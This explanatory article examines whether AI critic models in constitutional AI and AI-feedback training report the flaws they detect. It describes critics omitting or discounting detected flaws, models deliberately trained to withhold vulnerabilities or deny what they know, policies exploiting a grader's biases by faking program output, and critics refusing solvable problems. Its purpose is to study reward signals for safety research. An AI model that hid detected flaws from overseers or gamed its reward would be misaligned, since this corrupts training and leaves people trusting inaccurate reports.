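# Whether AI critics in constitutional and AI-feedback training report what they actually detect

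## How a critic model supplies the training signal

Constitutional AI is a way to train language models in which a language model does much of the judging that people used to do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in 2022. It is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and several large developers now use some version of it.

These methods are based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, paid workers read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use tens of thousands of these marks to train a *preference model*, which can then score any answer. They train the language model using that score as its reward, so it gradually gives more of the kinds of answer that score well. AI feedback keeps most of this process but replaces the workers with a model.

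The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *critic* is any model whose evaluation of the policy's answers feeds into that training. The critic may be a copy of the policy. It applies a *constitution*, which is a set of written principles. Its *report* is whatever output the training can use, whether a paragraph, a verdict or a number. Nothing else the critic detects reaches the policy, so a flaw missing from the report goes uncorrected. Whether critics report what they detect depends partly on the form of the report.

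### One prompt through the 2022 pipeline

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) starts with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it went along with most harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model gives made-up advice to use an app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then append an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and the model writes a critique saying that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble. In this stage, the same model writes the answer, critique and revision in one continuous text.

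Each principle consists of a critique instruction and a matching revision instruction. The constitution for this stage held 16 principles, many of them nearly interchangeable, which the researchers admit they picked ad hoc. They ran four rounds of revision per prompt, drawing one principle at random for each round. The prompts were written to bait a model into harmful output, a practice called "red-teaming". Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them and a model generated another 140,335, for a total of 182,831 prompts and roughly 731,000 revisions. The researchers then joined each revision directly to its prompt, as if it had been the first answer, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the result, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. They left the critiques out of the training data, so the model was trained on the improved wifi answer without the criticism that led to it.

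Bai and colleagues take the wifi prompt no further, but their method settles what would happen to it in the reinforcement stage. The fine-tuned model writes two answers. Say that (A) is a flat refusal, while (B) refuses, explains the objection and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. A separate feedback model, typically a plain pretrained one, receives the conversation, both answers, and a principle from a second set of 16. One of these asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The text breaks off at the point where the feedback model has to name an option. The researchers read off the probability it gives to each and rescale the two so that they add up to one. If it gives 0.2 to (A) and 0.6 to (B), then

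label for (B) = 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75

This is a *soft label*. A hard label would record 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, however close the contest.

The preference model is trained on the critic's labels. In the standard form of this training, the gap between two scores represents the log-odds that one answer is better than the other, so a label of 0.75 for (B) pushes its score towards ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, above the score of (A). The more confident the critic's label, the larger the gap the preference model learns. Bai and colleagues trained their preference model on 182,831 of these machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness, one per red-team prompt, and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People therefore supplied about two-fifths of the labels, none of them about harm. The fine-tuned model was then the starting policy for reinforcement learning, which used the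 preference model's scores as the reward.

### Prose, probabilities and clamped verdicts

The critic reports in prose during the supervised stage and as a probability alone during the reinforcement learning stage. Bai and colleagues also tried combining the two by having the feedback model write out its reasoning step by step (a "chain of thought") before they read off its choice.

Written reasoning significantly improved the larger models' accuracy on 438 test comparisons designed to probe helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But the reasoning usually ended by declaring one option the winner, which pushed the model's probabilities close to 0 or 1. They were no longer well calibrated, meaning that a stated 95% did not correspond to being right 95% of the time. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers. To reduce this problem, the researchers limited the probabilities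 to a fixed range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, but 40% to 60% helped more, so the researchers chose the narrower range.

The clamp is severe. On the log-odds scale, a label of 0.99 asks for a score gap of about 4.6, and a label of 0.6 for a gap of about 0.4. Since reasoning had pushed most labels to one extreme or the other, most of them must have ended up at exactly 0.4 or 0.6. A pair in which one answer explains how to rob a shop and a pair in which one answer is a touch brusque then reach the preference model as differences of the same size. The critic may have written a page of careful reasoning, and what survives is which answer won. (The preference model can recover some of the gradation by pooling many comparisons, because close contests produce less consistent winners.)

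Without reasoning, soft labels did much better than hard ones, and the feedback model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. The labels with the most usable information about how strongly the model preferred one response therefore came with no reasons for a human to read. Averaging over several chains of thought would have been a way around this, and averaging five brought a small further gain in accuracy on the test comparisons, but it multiplies the compute needed for every label.

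### Whether the critiques were needed

Bai and colleagues checked whether the written critique was doing any work. They had models revise harmful answers in two ways, with a critique first and without one, and scored both sets of revisions for harmlessness with the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. For small models, critiques led to better revisions. For large ones they made no noticeable difference. (Elsewhere the paper puts this more favourably: the introduction presents critiques as an improvement, and a caption has them slightly ahead at every size.)

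In samples from the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers also found that some critiques were reasonable but many were inaccurate or overstated. In an appendix example about stealing from a grocery store, the second revision opens by calling theft unethical and illegal, yet the third critique faults it for not saying that theft is illegal. The fourth critique says the discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the randomly chosen principle was the one about age-appropriateness, and the final revision doesn't mention the law at all. Even so, the first revision had already removed the shoplifting tips, and none of the later ones brought them back.

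Some of the overstatement probably comes from the instructions. Several are worded as if the response has a fault ("Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful") or call for the strongest argument that it has one. A model that follows them will criticize even a faultless response.

The researchers kept the critique step anyway because they thought it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Their own result weakens that argument, because if a large model revises just as well without a critique, the critique is poor evidence of what guided the revision. Still, the test compared average scores, and critiques could matter for particular prompts, especially ones with subtle harms, without changing the average.

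The pipeline worked as a training method. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human feedback, and the new models hardly ever gave evasive refusals. Overtrained models became preachy or responded to harmful prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which the preference model evidently rewarded. The pipeline's design has held up better than these results, which are four years old and come from models far weaker than today's critics. The error rate of critiques in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of the error rate today.

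### How developers use AI feedback now

Constitutions have become much longer, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) runs to over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, whereas the new one mostly explains reasons. In its announcement, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand why a behaviour is desirable in order to exercise judgement in situations the rules don't cover. Claude still acts as a critic. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training conversations and suitable answers, and to rank possible answers, all of which can be used to train later models. The announcement doesn't explain how a ranking becomes a reward.

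A more detailed constitution may not make for a better critic. Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the Role of 'Constitutions' for Learning from AI Feedback*, used four constitutions to improve communication with patients in medical interviews, and had 215 people compare the results. Detailed constitutions did better on emotive qualities, but no constitution beat the baseline on gathering and giving information. The study covers only one domain and an older generation of models, but it suggests that some skills are hard to teach through a critic however much guidance the critic gets.

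A document of that length is also awkward to score against all at once, and one solution is to split it up. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to translate Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, grading guidance and the passage it came from. One item covers overstating certainty, and another covers excessively harsh feedback. AI feedback then supplied initial weights, which developers can adjust.

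A list of criteria like this is a *rubric*. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a constitution as criteria fixed before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric as criteria fitted to a particular prompt or domain. They write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

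Here s is the critic's score on one criterion c, and w is that criterion's weight. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies the idea to models that search for sources and write long answers, and its critic scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

An invented rubric for the earlier wifi prompt might have three items: the answer offers no means of breaking in (weight 3), explains why not (weight 1), and suggests a lawful way to get online (weight 1). The flat refusal would score 3 out of 5. The fuller refusal might score 4.5, if the critic finds its suggestion a bit thin. If the fuller refusal also pointed the user to a free public network that does not exist, a critic that noticed would have no item under which to report the error. *DR Tulu* argues that concrete items leave less room for a critic's biases, which is plausible, but they also leave less room for its other observations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025)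 compares this explicit scoring with an implicit kind, where the critic sees the whole checklist and gives one overall score. An unlisted flaw can then affect the score, but we can't tell what the score reflects.

Rubrics can also be generated automatically. *Thomson* (2026) generated descriptions of how a model that follows its constitution should behave on contentious issues, reviewed some of them by hand, and then used a testing tool to produce an unlimited supply of questions designed to make the model depart from that behavior. The descriptions served as the rubric for the reward.

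The critic's output has changed too. A classic preference model outputs only a score, while a *generative reward model* is a language model that writes an evaluation and then gives its verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) prompts the critic to propose its own rubric and then choose the better of two answers, while the critic in *EnGRICH* (2026) writes a critique along with its final choice. Both projects also train the critic to evaluate on better grounds, which is separate from using its verdict to train a policy. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, describes using such critics widely in its *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). Rules check the tasks with verifiable answers, and generative reward models assess qualities like helpfulness, relevance and level of detail in chat, coding and search agents. The company uses several alternative rubrics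 so that the policy cannot simply learn to exploit one. Shan and Shao list many other rubric-guided methods, including some for agents and for models that handle images or audio.

Some training setups have no preference model. In the experiments of *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each answer against a constitution, and the result is the reward over 60 steps of reinforcement learning. Each report therefore matters more than it did in 2022, when the critic labelled comparisons before reinforcement learning began and a preference model trained on many of those labels averaged out occasional misjudgements. A critic inside the loop grades new answers from a policy that is adapting to it. Consistent errors affect the reward in both setups, but when the critic is in the loop, the policy can learn to produce answers that trigger them.

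The critic may also be the policy itself. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a process in which the model writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, then ranks them in pairs against a mixture of rubrics, most of which it may weigh against its own prior judgement. Self-grading can also shorten training. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports that computing rewards with a separate model took up 70 to 80 percent of each training step, and that letting the policy grade itself shortened steps by up to 30 percent. Its preliminary observations suggest that the model's ability to score did not degrade during training, though a critic whose ability is stable can still misjudge its own work. Moonshot also keeps updating the critic on tasks whose answers a program can check, hoping that a model which gets better at recognising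 wrong proofs or broken code will also get better at judging essays and refusals.

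## What it means to detect a flaw and to report it

A critic that recognises that a proof is wrong can still give it a good mark. Studies often measure detecting and reporting a flaw with a single score. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, defined critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". They asked models for an analysis followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect, and scored only the verdict. A model therefore got full credit if it rejected a wrong answer for a silly reason, and none if it described the error accurately but accepted the answer.

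In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) separated detecting a flaw from reporting it. They had the same models classify an answer as flawed or not and, as a separate task, write a critique pointing out a flaw.

A critic *detects* a flaw when it has information that separates flawed answers from sound ones. Its *report* is any output that training can use or a human overseer can read. The same verdict can be evidence of detection in an experiment and a report in training, where it reaches the policy. A failure to report a detected flaw therefore appears as a mismatch between two of the critic's outputs, or between its outputs and its internal activity.

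### Tests for detection

The simplest test gives a critic two answers that differ only in the flaw. If the critic consistently chooses the sound answer, it has detected some difference between them. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o expanded correct answers into short explanations, then wrote a counterpart to each with one planted error, such as a fabricated fact or a missing qualification. Judges saw every pair in both orders and chose the better answer.

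A test of a critic needs a sound counterpart for each flawed item, because a critic can catch every flaw by objecting to everything. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models whether references were valid. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones. Yang and Wang (2026) found a similar case in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, which used 30 pairs of mechanics problems, with one problem in each pair solvable and the other physically impossible. gpt-oss-120b refused 10 of the impossible problems and 14 of the solvable ones, always saying that the calculations were too hard to do by hand.

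A critic's probabilities can show that it detects a flaw even when its yes-or-no answer does not. Saunders and colleagues took the probability a model gave to "yes, this has a flaw" and divided it by the total for "yes" and "no". Suppose the result is 0.3 for a flawed answer and 0.1 for a matching answer without the flaw. Asked for a yes or no, the critic will say that neither has a flaw. But if the flawed answer gets the higher figure across many such pairs, the critic has information that its yes-or-no answers don't show.

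Researchers can also look for information about flaws in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from those numbers which answers have flaws. The probe can succeed even when nothing in the model's output indicates a flaw.

These tests can give different results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges' scores for single answers often conflicted with their choices when they compared the same answers side by side. A claim that a critic detects a flaw is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which test was used.

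### What internal information can establish

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish three claims about information inside a judge, each stronger than the one before.

In the weakest sense, a critic holds information about a flaw if a probe can predict the right verdict from the critic's activations. Tree rings hold information about past droughts in this sense, since a trained person can read them, but the tree doesn't use the record. The probe may also work out part of the verdict itself. If the activations encode a reference's authors and journal, a probe with enough labelled examples could learn which combinations tend to be fake, even if the critic never combined the two.

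A stronger claim is that the activations influence the verdict. To test this, researchers edit the activations while the judge is running, for example by copying in values from a run on another answer, and see whether the verdict changes. A change shows that those activations can affect the verdict. It doesn't show that information about the flaw caused the change, because the copied values also carry much other information, and an edit can put the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

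The strongest claim is that the critic used information about the flaw to reach its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram establish decodability and influence in dozens of judges but do not settle whether the judges use the information. Erasing only that information during an ordinary run might provide evidence of use. If the flawed answer's score then rose while the score of the matching answer without the flaw did not change, the critic had probably been relying on the information.

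Decodability shows that a critic held information missing from its report, but not that the critic reached a conclusion and withheld it.

### Five outcomes for one invented citation

Xu and colleagues found a suspicious reference in a paper from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It credits Alex Brown and James Wilson with a 2023 article in the *Journal of Software Engineering* on using adaptive watermarks to protect source code. Xu and colleagues could not find this article. Suppose a policy is asked how to stop people copying software and cites this reference to support its main claim, and a critic then evaluates the answer.

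The critic may miss the flaw, in which case neither its choices nor its activations distinguish this answer from an otherwise identical one with a genuine source. A critic that regularly misses a whole kind of flaw has a *blind spot*, and honest reporting won't reveal it, because the critic has nothing to report. A critic can have a blind spot for one kind of flaw and still be good at detecting another. On a hard set of pairs that Li and colleagues built, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the sound answer 81 percent of the time when the flaw was a fabricated fact, but 37 percent when it was a missing qualification. The second figure comes from only 30 items and is compatible with guessing.

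An *omission* is a flaw that the critic detects but does not report. In this case, the critic prefers the twin with the genuine source regardless of the order in which the two appear, but its critique describes the flawed answer only as clear and well organised. Identifying an omission requires a measurement of detection separate from the critique.

A critic can also state the flaw and then *discount* it, for example by writing that the cited article does not seem to exist but still giving the answer nine out of ten. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from school mathematics marking. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that a student had replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, labelled this a "Major Error", and awarded 11 points out of 14. The expert had given 2. Gemini explained that it was giving credit for later steps that followed sensibly from the mistake. Many teachers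 do this, but the rubric didn't allow it here. Discounting is a fault only when the flaw should count under the constitution or rubric.

The critic may also invent a flaw, for example by calling a genuine reference fake. This was the usual result in the test by Xu and colleagues, where the 13 models accepted on average only 15 of the 50 valid references. Training on an invented flaw teaches the policy to avoid something harmless.

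Finally, the verdict may rest on a cause that the critic never states. The critic marks the answer down and gives the Brown and Wilson reference as its reason, but what lowered the mark was the answer's length. The reasons a critic writes are its *rationale*, and a rationale is *faithful* if it names what in fact moved the verdict. This one is true and unfaithful. Swapping in a genuine article would help to expose it, because the mark would stay low. (It could also stay low if the citation and the length were each enough to sink the answer, so one swap doesn't settle the matter.)

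Yang and Wang show how one flaw can lead to several of these outcomes. Their models were solving problems, not judging answers, but each reply contained both prose and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", so the two can be compared. In one impossible problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads must lift the left end by about 3.5 mm, yet the problem includes a gauge reading that shows it moving down. Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading. Sonnet 5 discussed the reading and took it as proof that the end had stayed down, which is a miss even though its reply contained the decisive evidence. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading contradicted the mechanics, solved the problem without it, and returned "solved".

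That last pattern was typical of the three recent Anthropic models that Yang and Wang examined most closely. The models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw, according to AI raters, and 11 went on to answer a corrected problem. A training pipeline that read only the status would miss flaws that a person would learn of from the prose.

### A worked case with 100 answers

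Take 100 flawed answers, each with a sound twin. The critic picks the sound twin 80 times. Some of those picks are luck, since a critic that guesses will be right about half the time. If it detects *d* flaws and guesses on the rest, then

80 = d + (100 − d)/2, so d = 60

Suppose its critiques name the flaw in 45 of the 100 answers, and it marks down 36 of those 45. Then

omission rate = (60 − 45)/60 = 25%

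discounting rate = (45 − 36)/45 = 20%

Of the 100 flaws, the critic misses 40, omits 15, discounts 9 and penalises 36. Without the correction for guessing, it would appear to leave out much more of what it detects, with 35 of 80 apparent detections (44 percent) unreported.

The calculation assumes that the critic detected every flaw it named. A critic that criticizes the sources in every answer will name some invented citations by chance. If 10 of the 45 were named this way, the critic reported only 35 of the 60 flaws it detected, and the omission rate rises to 42 percent. Counting how often the critic makes the same complaint about sound twins would reveal this. The calculation also assumes that the critic marks answers down only for flaws it names. If it marks down other answers without naming their flaws, some of its verdicts have unstated causes.

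The guessing correction assumes that detection is all or nothing, but a critic with weak evidence about all 100 pairs could also pick correctly 80 times without having detected any particular 60 flaws. The correction also assumes that when the critic guesses, it is equally likely to pick either answer. If the critic instead always falls back on the first answer, showing each pair in both orders helps. The critic will get each undetected pair right in one order and wrong in the other, so the 60 detected pairs are the ones it gets right both times.

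A harder problem is that the twin test shows the critic two answers side by side, while a critique usually concerns one. Comparing the answers may reveal the flaw. If so, some of the 15 omissions would be flaws the critic failed to detect when it wrote its critiques. A fairer test would also measure detection on single answers.

An experiment with 100 pairs is also too small to show that the critic omits anything. The 95 percent interval around 80 correct picks runs from about 72 to 88, so the number of detected flaws could be anywhere from about 44 to 76. If the number of named flaws stays fixed at 45, the omission rate could be anywhere from zero to about 40 percent.

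Li and colleagues make a similar calculation with real judges. They multiply a judge's accuracy by the share of its correct verdicts whose rationale identifies the relevant error. On 245 hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 89.7 percent of the time, and its rationale identified the error in 85.7 percent of those verdicts, so it did both on 76.9 percent of pairs. GPT-4o-mini's rationales identified the error in 75 percent of its correct verdicts, but it chose correctly so seldom that its combined figure was 20.3 percent. The rationale scores have wide margins of error. Without a correction for guessing, they also can't show whether a judge that chose correctly but didn't mention the error had noticed it or guessed.

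*CausalT5k* (2026) reports figures on discounting from five older models, which had to decide whether a causal claim followed from a described scenario. The models named the flaw in the reasoning in 77 to 91 percent of 1,000 cases, but in about half of all cases they named it and then gave a final answer that ignored it. Dividing the second share by the first gives discounting rates of 54 to 66 percent, far above the 20 percent in the invented example.

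### Hard cases, and whether detection is knowledge

A critic may detect that an answer is bad without identifying a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise an author's writing style and guess that this author's answers tend to have problems. Citations offer similar cues. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, trained a classifier to tell invented references from genuine ones using only features of their text. Given one of each, it would rank the invented one as more suspect about 88 percent of the time. The generic author names and plausible journal title of Brown and Wilson's article are cues of this sort.

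A critic that works this way has detected that the answer is probably flawed, but not what the flaw is. If it writes "this reference looks made up, though I haven't checked", it has reported everything it detected, so it would be wrong to call the lack of detail an omission. It does omit something if it doesn't report the suspicion.

Other critics find the flaw only when asked to look for one. Yang and Wang retested some of their models with a new status field, which replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 went from rejecting 12 of the 30 impossible problems to rejecting all 30, and the older Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. The new field may largely have changed what Opus 5 reported, since in an earlier run it had stated the flaw every time it failed to reject a problem. Opus 4.8 had stated it in only 8 of 23 such replies, so the field probably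 prompted it to check as well. But with the new field, Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the sound twins instead of 24 and wrongly rejected two. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes the same trade-off in models that check reasoning, which catch more missing steps when given pointed prompts but also raise more false alarms.

It makes sense to measure detection under the prompt used in training. A critic that would find the invented citation if told to check references misses it in training if its prompt asks only about harm. Its ability to find the citation is useful to anyone redesigning the prompt, but doesn't improve the policy until the prompt changes.

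Detection can also depend on phrasing. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compared text that asked about a missing fact with text that asserted it. Models flagged the problem up to 42 percentage points less often when the text asserted the fact. A critic might therefore doubt the Brown and Wilson article when asked whether it exists, and accept it when a confident answer cites it in passing. Both responses are evidence of the critic's view of the article, but neither is enough to establish it alone.

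Most of the cases above fall short of knowledge in the ordinary sense, and Saunders and colleagues put "know" in quotation marks when they apply it to models. A person who knows that a reference is fake can say which one it is, doesn't change their mind when the question is reworded, and takes the fake into account when relying on the answer. A reaction to style is closer to a hunch. A critic that finds the flaw only on request doesn't yet know about it, though it could. One that changes its answer with the wording has no settled judgment. Information that only a probe can read may not be the critic's knowledge, just as a tree that carries a record of droughts doesn't know about them.

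The best candidates are replies like Fable 5.1's about the beam. The model identified the contradiction, worked out what the end of the beam must do, and used that in its calculation. The information clearly shaped the answer, but the model still gave the status as "solved".

### Omission without intent

Omission here means a gap between what a critic detects and what it reports, whatever the cause. Several causes are innocent. The report format may have no place for the flaw, as when a rubric has no item for invented sources. The critic may be unable to put the problem into words, which Saunders and colleagues compare to the way people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain how. Training may have favoured short or polite critiques. The critic may also have rated the flaw as unimportant, or corrected it without mentioning it, as a colleague might with an obvious typo.

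To count as deception, the critic would have to leave the flaw out because doing so would give someone a false belief. A gap between detection and report is no evidence of that. Better evidence would be omissions that depend on the audience. For instance, a critic might report invented citations when told that a librarian would check its work, but leave them out when told that nobody would. Even that could reflect greater effort under scrutiny, unless tests showed that the critic had detected the invented citations equally well both times.

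When a critic detects a flaw but doesn't report it, the policy gets the same reward whatever the reason, but the reason matters for fixing the critic. Adding a field to the report can help if the critic had nowhere to record the flaw, but a critic that was withholding it could leave the new field blank.

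## Why AI-feedback training needs critics that report what they know

A model can hold information that its training never gives it a reason to state. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the security camera will show, and the AI carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. A plan that stops a thief gives good footage, but so does a plan that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal. The predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its calculations to predict the footage so well, but people who watch the footage just see a diamond.

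Christiano and colleagues consider the obvious remedy, which is to add a *reporter* that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on easy cases, where they know the answer, and hope that it stays accurate on hard ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into words, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. On easy cases they give identical answers, so they get identical scores. When the footage is faked, the translator says the diamond is gone, but the simulator says it is still there. If the people labelling the easy cases make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it repeats them.

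Critics can differ in the same way. Suppose a policy writes code with a security hole that reviewers would overlook, and the critic can tell this code from secure code. A critic that works like the translator reports the hole, while one that works like the simulator calls the code secure, as a reviewer would. A developer who compares the two critics on code that reviewers fully understand will find no difference.

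The analogy is imperfect because the SmartVault's reporter was trained to answer questions, while a plain pretrained critic has only learned to predict text, much of it written by people. If anything, the critic starts out closer to the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on ELK by the end of 2022, but Finke and Bhatnagar (2026) still call it a key problem in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They trained models to withhold software vulnerabilities when the overseer seems not to know the answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model that replies as if the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. So a language model can use information it won't state. But these researchers deliberately trained this behavior, so their models don't show how often ordinary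 training produces it.

The concern about critics rests on four claims: the policy learns only from what the critic reports, the critic can detect some flaws that people can't, nothing in the critic's training guarantees that it reports them, and the policy's training favours flaws that go unreported. If all four are true, the policy can get worse in ways that its reward doesn't reflect and its overseers don't notice.

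### The policy learns only from reports

This is close to true by definition, but it may seem to ask too much of the critic. An advantage of soft labels, which are probabilities, is that a critic can be useful without putting what it detects into words. If an invented citation makes the critic slightly less likely to prefer an answer, the label shifts and the policy learns to avoid such citations, even though the critic never mentioned them.

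A critic is asked a particular question about two answers and responds with a probability, so a flaw it detects affects training only if it changes that probability. If the question is which answer is less harmful, the critic may detect an invented citation and still give the same probability. Bai and colleagues found that these probabilities, used as soft labels, were well calibrated, but they tested this on comparisons that researchers had written and ranked, so the result is little evidence about flaws that the researchers would have missed.

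The policy can also learn from revisions that fix flaws the written critique doesn't mention. Revision improved answers even when the critiques were poor or absent, so a model can evidently fix a flaw without reporting it. However, the preference model that scored those revisions was trained on human judgements, so its scores don't measure whether revision also removes flaws that people overlook.

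### The critic can detect some flaws that people can't

In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, labellers found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model. Models could already point out flaws that people had overlooked, although some were nit-picks, and the labellers could confirm the flaws once they knew where to look. Saunders and colleagues also imagine a harder case, a common security vulnerability that no human has discovered. Human labels would mark the vulnerable code as secure, so a model trained on those labels would not learn to reject it.

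Critics probably need no elicitation to report most of the harms the 2022 pipeline was trying to fix. When an answer explains how to rob a shop, the critic and any reader will agree that it is harmful, and anyone can check the label. Models chose the better answer in well over 90 percent of an early set of 221 comparisons, which is why Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder ones. Elicitation matters more in recent uses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, describes how developers now use rubrics and model judges for medicine, science and open-ended writing. In these fields a wrong answer can look fine to anyone but a specialist.

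### Nothing in the critic's training guarantees a report

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and human feedback rewards it for output that raters like. A rater who can't see a security hole gives the same score to a critic that missed it and one that found it but didn't report it. A critic that reports the hole may even get a lower score if the rater mistakes the report for a false alarm.

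Optimists reply that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Finding a bug might take a day, while confirming it takes a minute once someone has pointed to the line. Developers can therefore reward critics for each flaw that a person confirms. Saunders and colleagues suggest that this could work even for the undiscovered vulnerability, because a critic might predict that a person could verify it. The critic can therefore report flaws that people don't already know about, as long as they can follow its explanation.

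This is probably the best answer to the worry about training, but it rewards critics for confirmed flaws rather than for complete reports. A critic can do well by naming several trivial flaws and leaving out a serious one that is harder to explain. Checking is also not always easier. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging the plan may depend on hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

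Another hope is that honest reporting is the easiest thing for a model to learn. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, and that copying raters, including all their mistakes, may be complicated. Experiments that train a strong model on a weaker model's labels give this some support, because the strong model avoids some of the weaker model's errors, though not all. Harris and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be systematic ones that a simple rule can capture, such as agreeing with the user. Approving code that looks tidy would be another such rule.

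### Training favours flaws that go unreported

Some flaws make an answer look better. An invented citation, for instance, can make a weak claim look well supported. Suppose this adds 0.2 to the reward when the critic doesn't report the flaw, and that the answer loses 1 when it does. If the critic reports the flaw with probability *q*, the expected effect on the reward is

0.2(1 − q) − q = 0.2 − 1.2q

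The flaw pays whenever *q* is below one sixth. To be reported, a flaw must first be detected, so *q* is the detection rate multiplied by the share of detections that the critic reports. Take a critic that detects the flaw half the time:

reports 30 percent of detections: q = 0.15, effect = 0.2 − 0.18 = +0.02

reports 90 percent of detections: q = 0.45, effect = 0.2 − 0.54 = −0.34

The critic detects invented citations equally well in both cases, but it trains the policy to invent them in one and to stop in the other. Better detection would also help, but only up to a point. If the critic reported just one detection in ten, inventing citations would still raise the policy's average score even if the critic detected them every time. If the critic gives the flaw little weight, so that reporting it lowers an answer's score by only 0.2, inventing citations raises the average score until the critic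 reports the flaw half the time.

These numbers are invented, and they apply to a critic whose failures are systematic. Random mistakes do much less damage. Suppose 80 percent of labels favour the sound answer over the flawed one, and then a fifth of all labels flip at random. The sound answer wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time, so its lead shrinks from 60 points to 36. In general, flipping labels at rate *e* multiplies the lead by 1 − 2*e*. The order of the two answers stays the same as long as *e* is below one half, and more labels can make up for the weaker signal.

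Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive the same factor for noise that reverses all the rewards in a group of answers at once. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. Reversing the rewards in 20 percent of the groups left the average score within one percentage point of clean training, although the margin of error allows a larger loss. In a single run that used a small model instead of real tests to judge the answers, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704. Plesner and colleagues say their random flips do not model persistent blind spots.

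AI supervision can bring in systematic bias as well as random noise, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by writing a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A policy can learn to write answers that a critic's bias favours, but it can't exploit random noise in the critic's feedback. Omissions act like bias when the critic keeps leaving out the same kind of flaw, because answers with that flaw keep scoring higher than they should.

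Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, one model's final accuracy fell from 85.6 to 82.2 percent. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, because the model learned to write code and make up the output. When the "python" error occurred only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it. This result looks like the break-even point in the arithmetic above, though the setting is different.

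A policy also has to find a flaw before it can exploit it. Another model in these experiments never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty checker did not harm it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking*, Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to exploit six of the eight biases that the researchers had planted in a judge, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. So policies tend to learn to exploit unreported flaws during training, but they won't find all of them.

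### When a policy learns what its critic lets through

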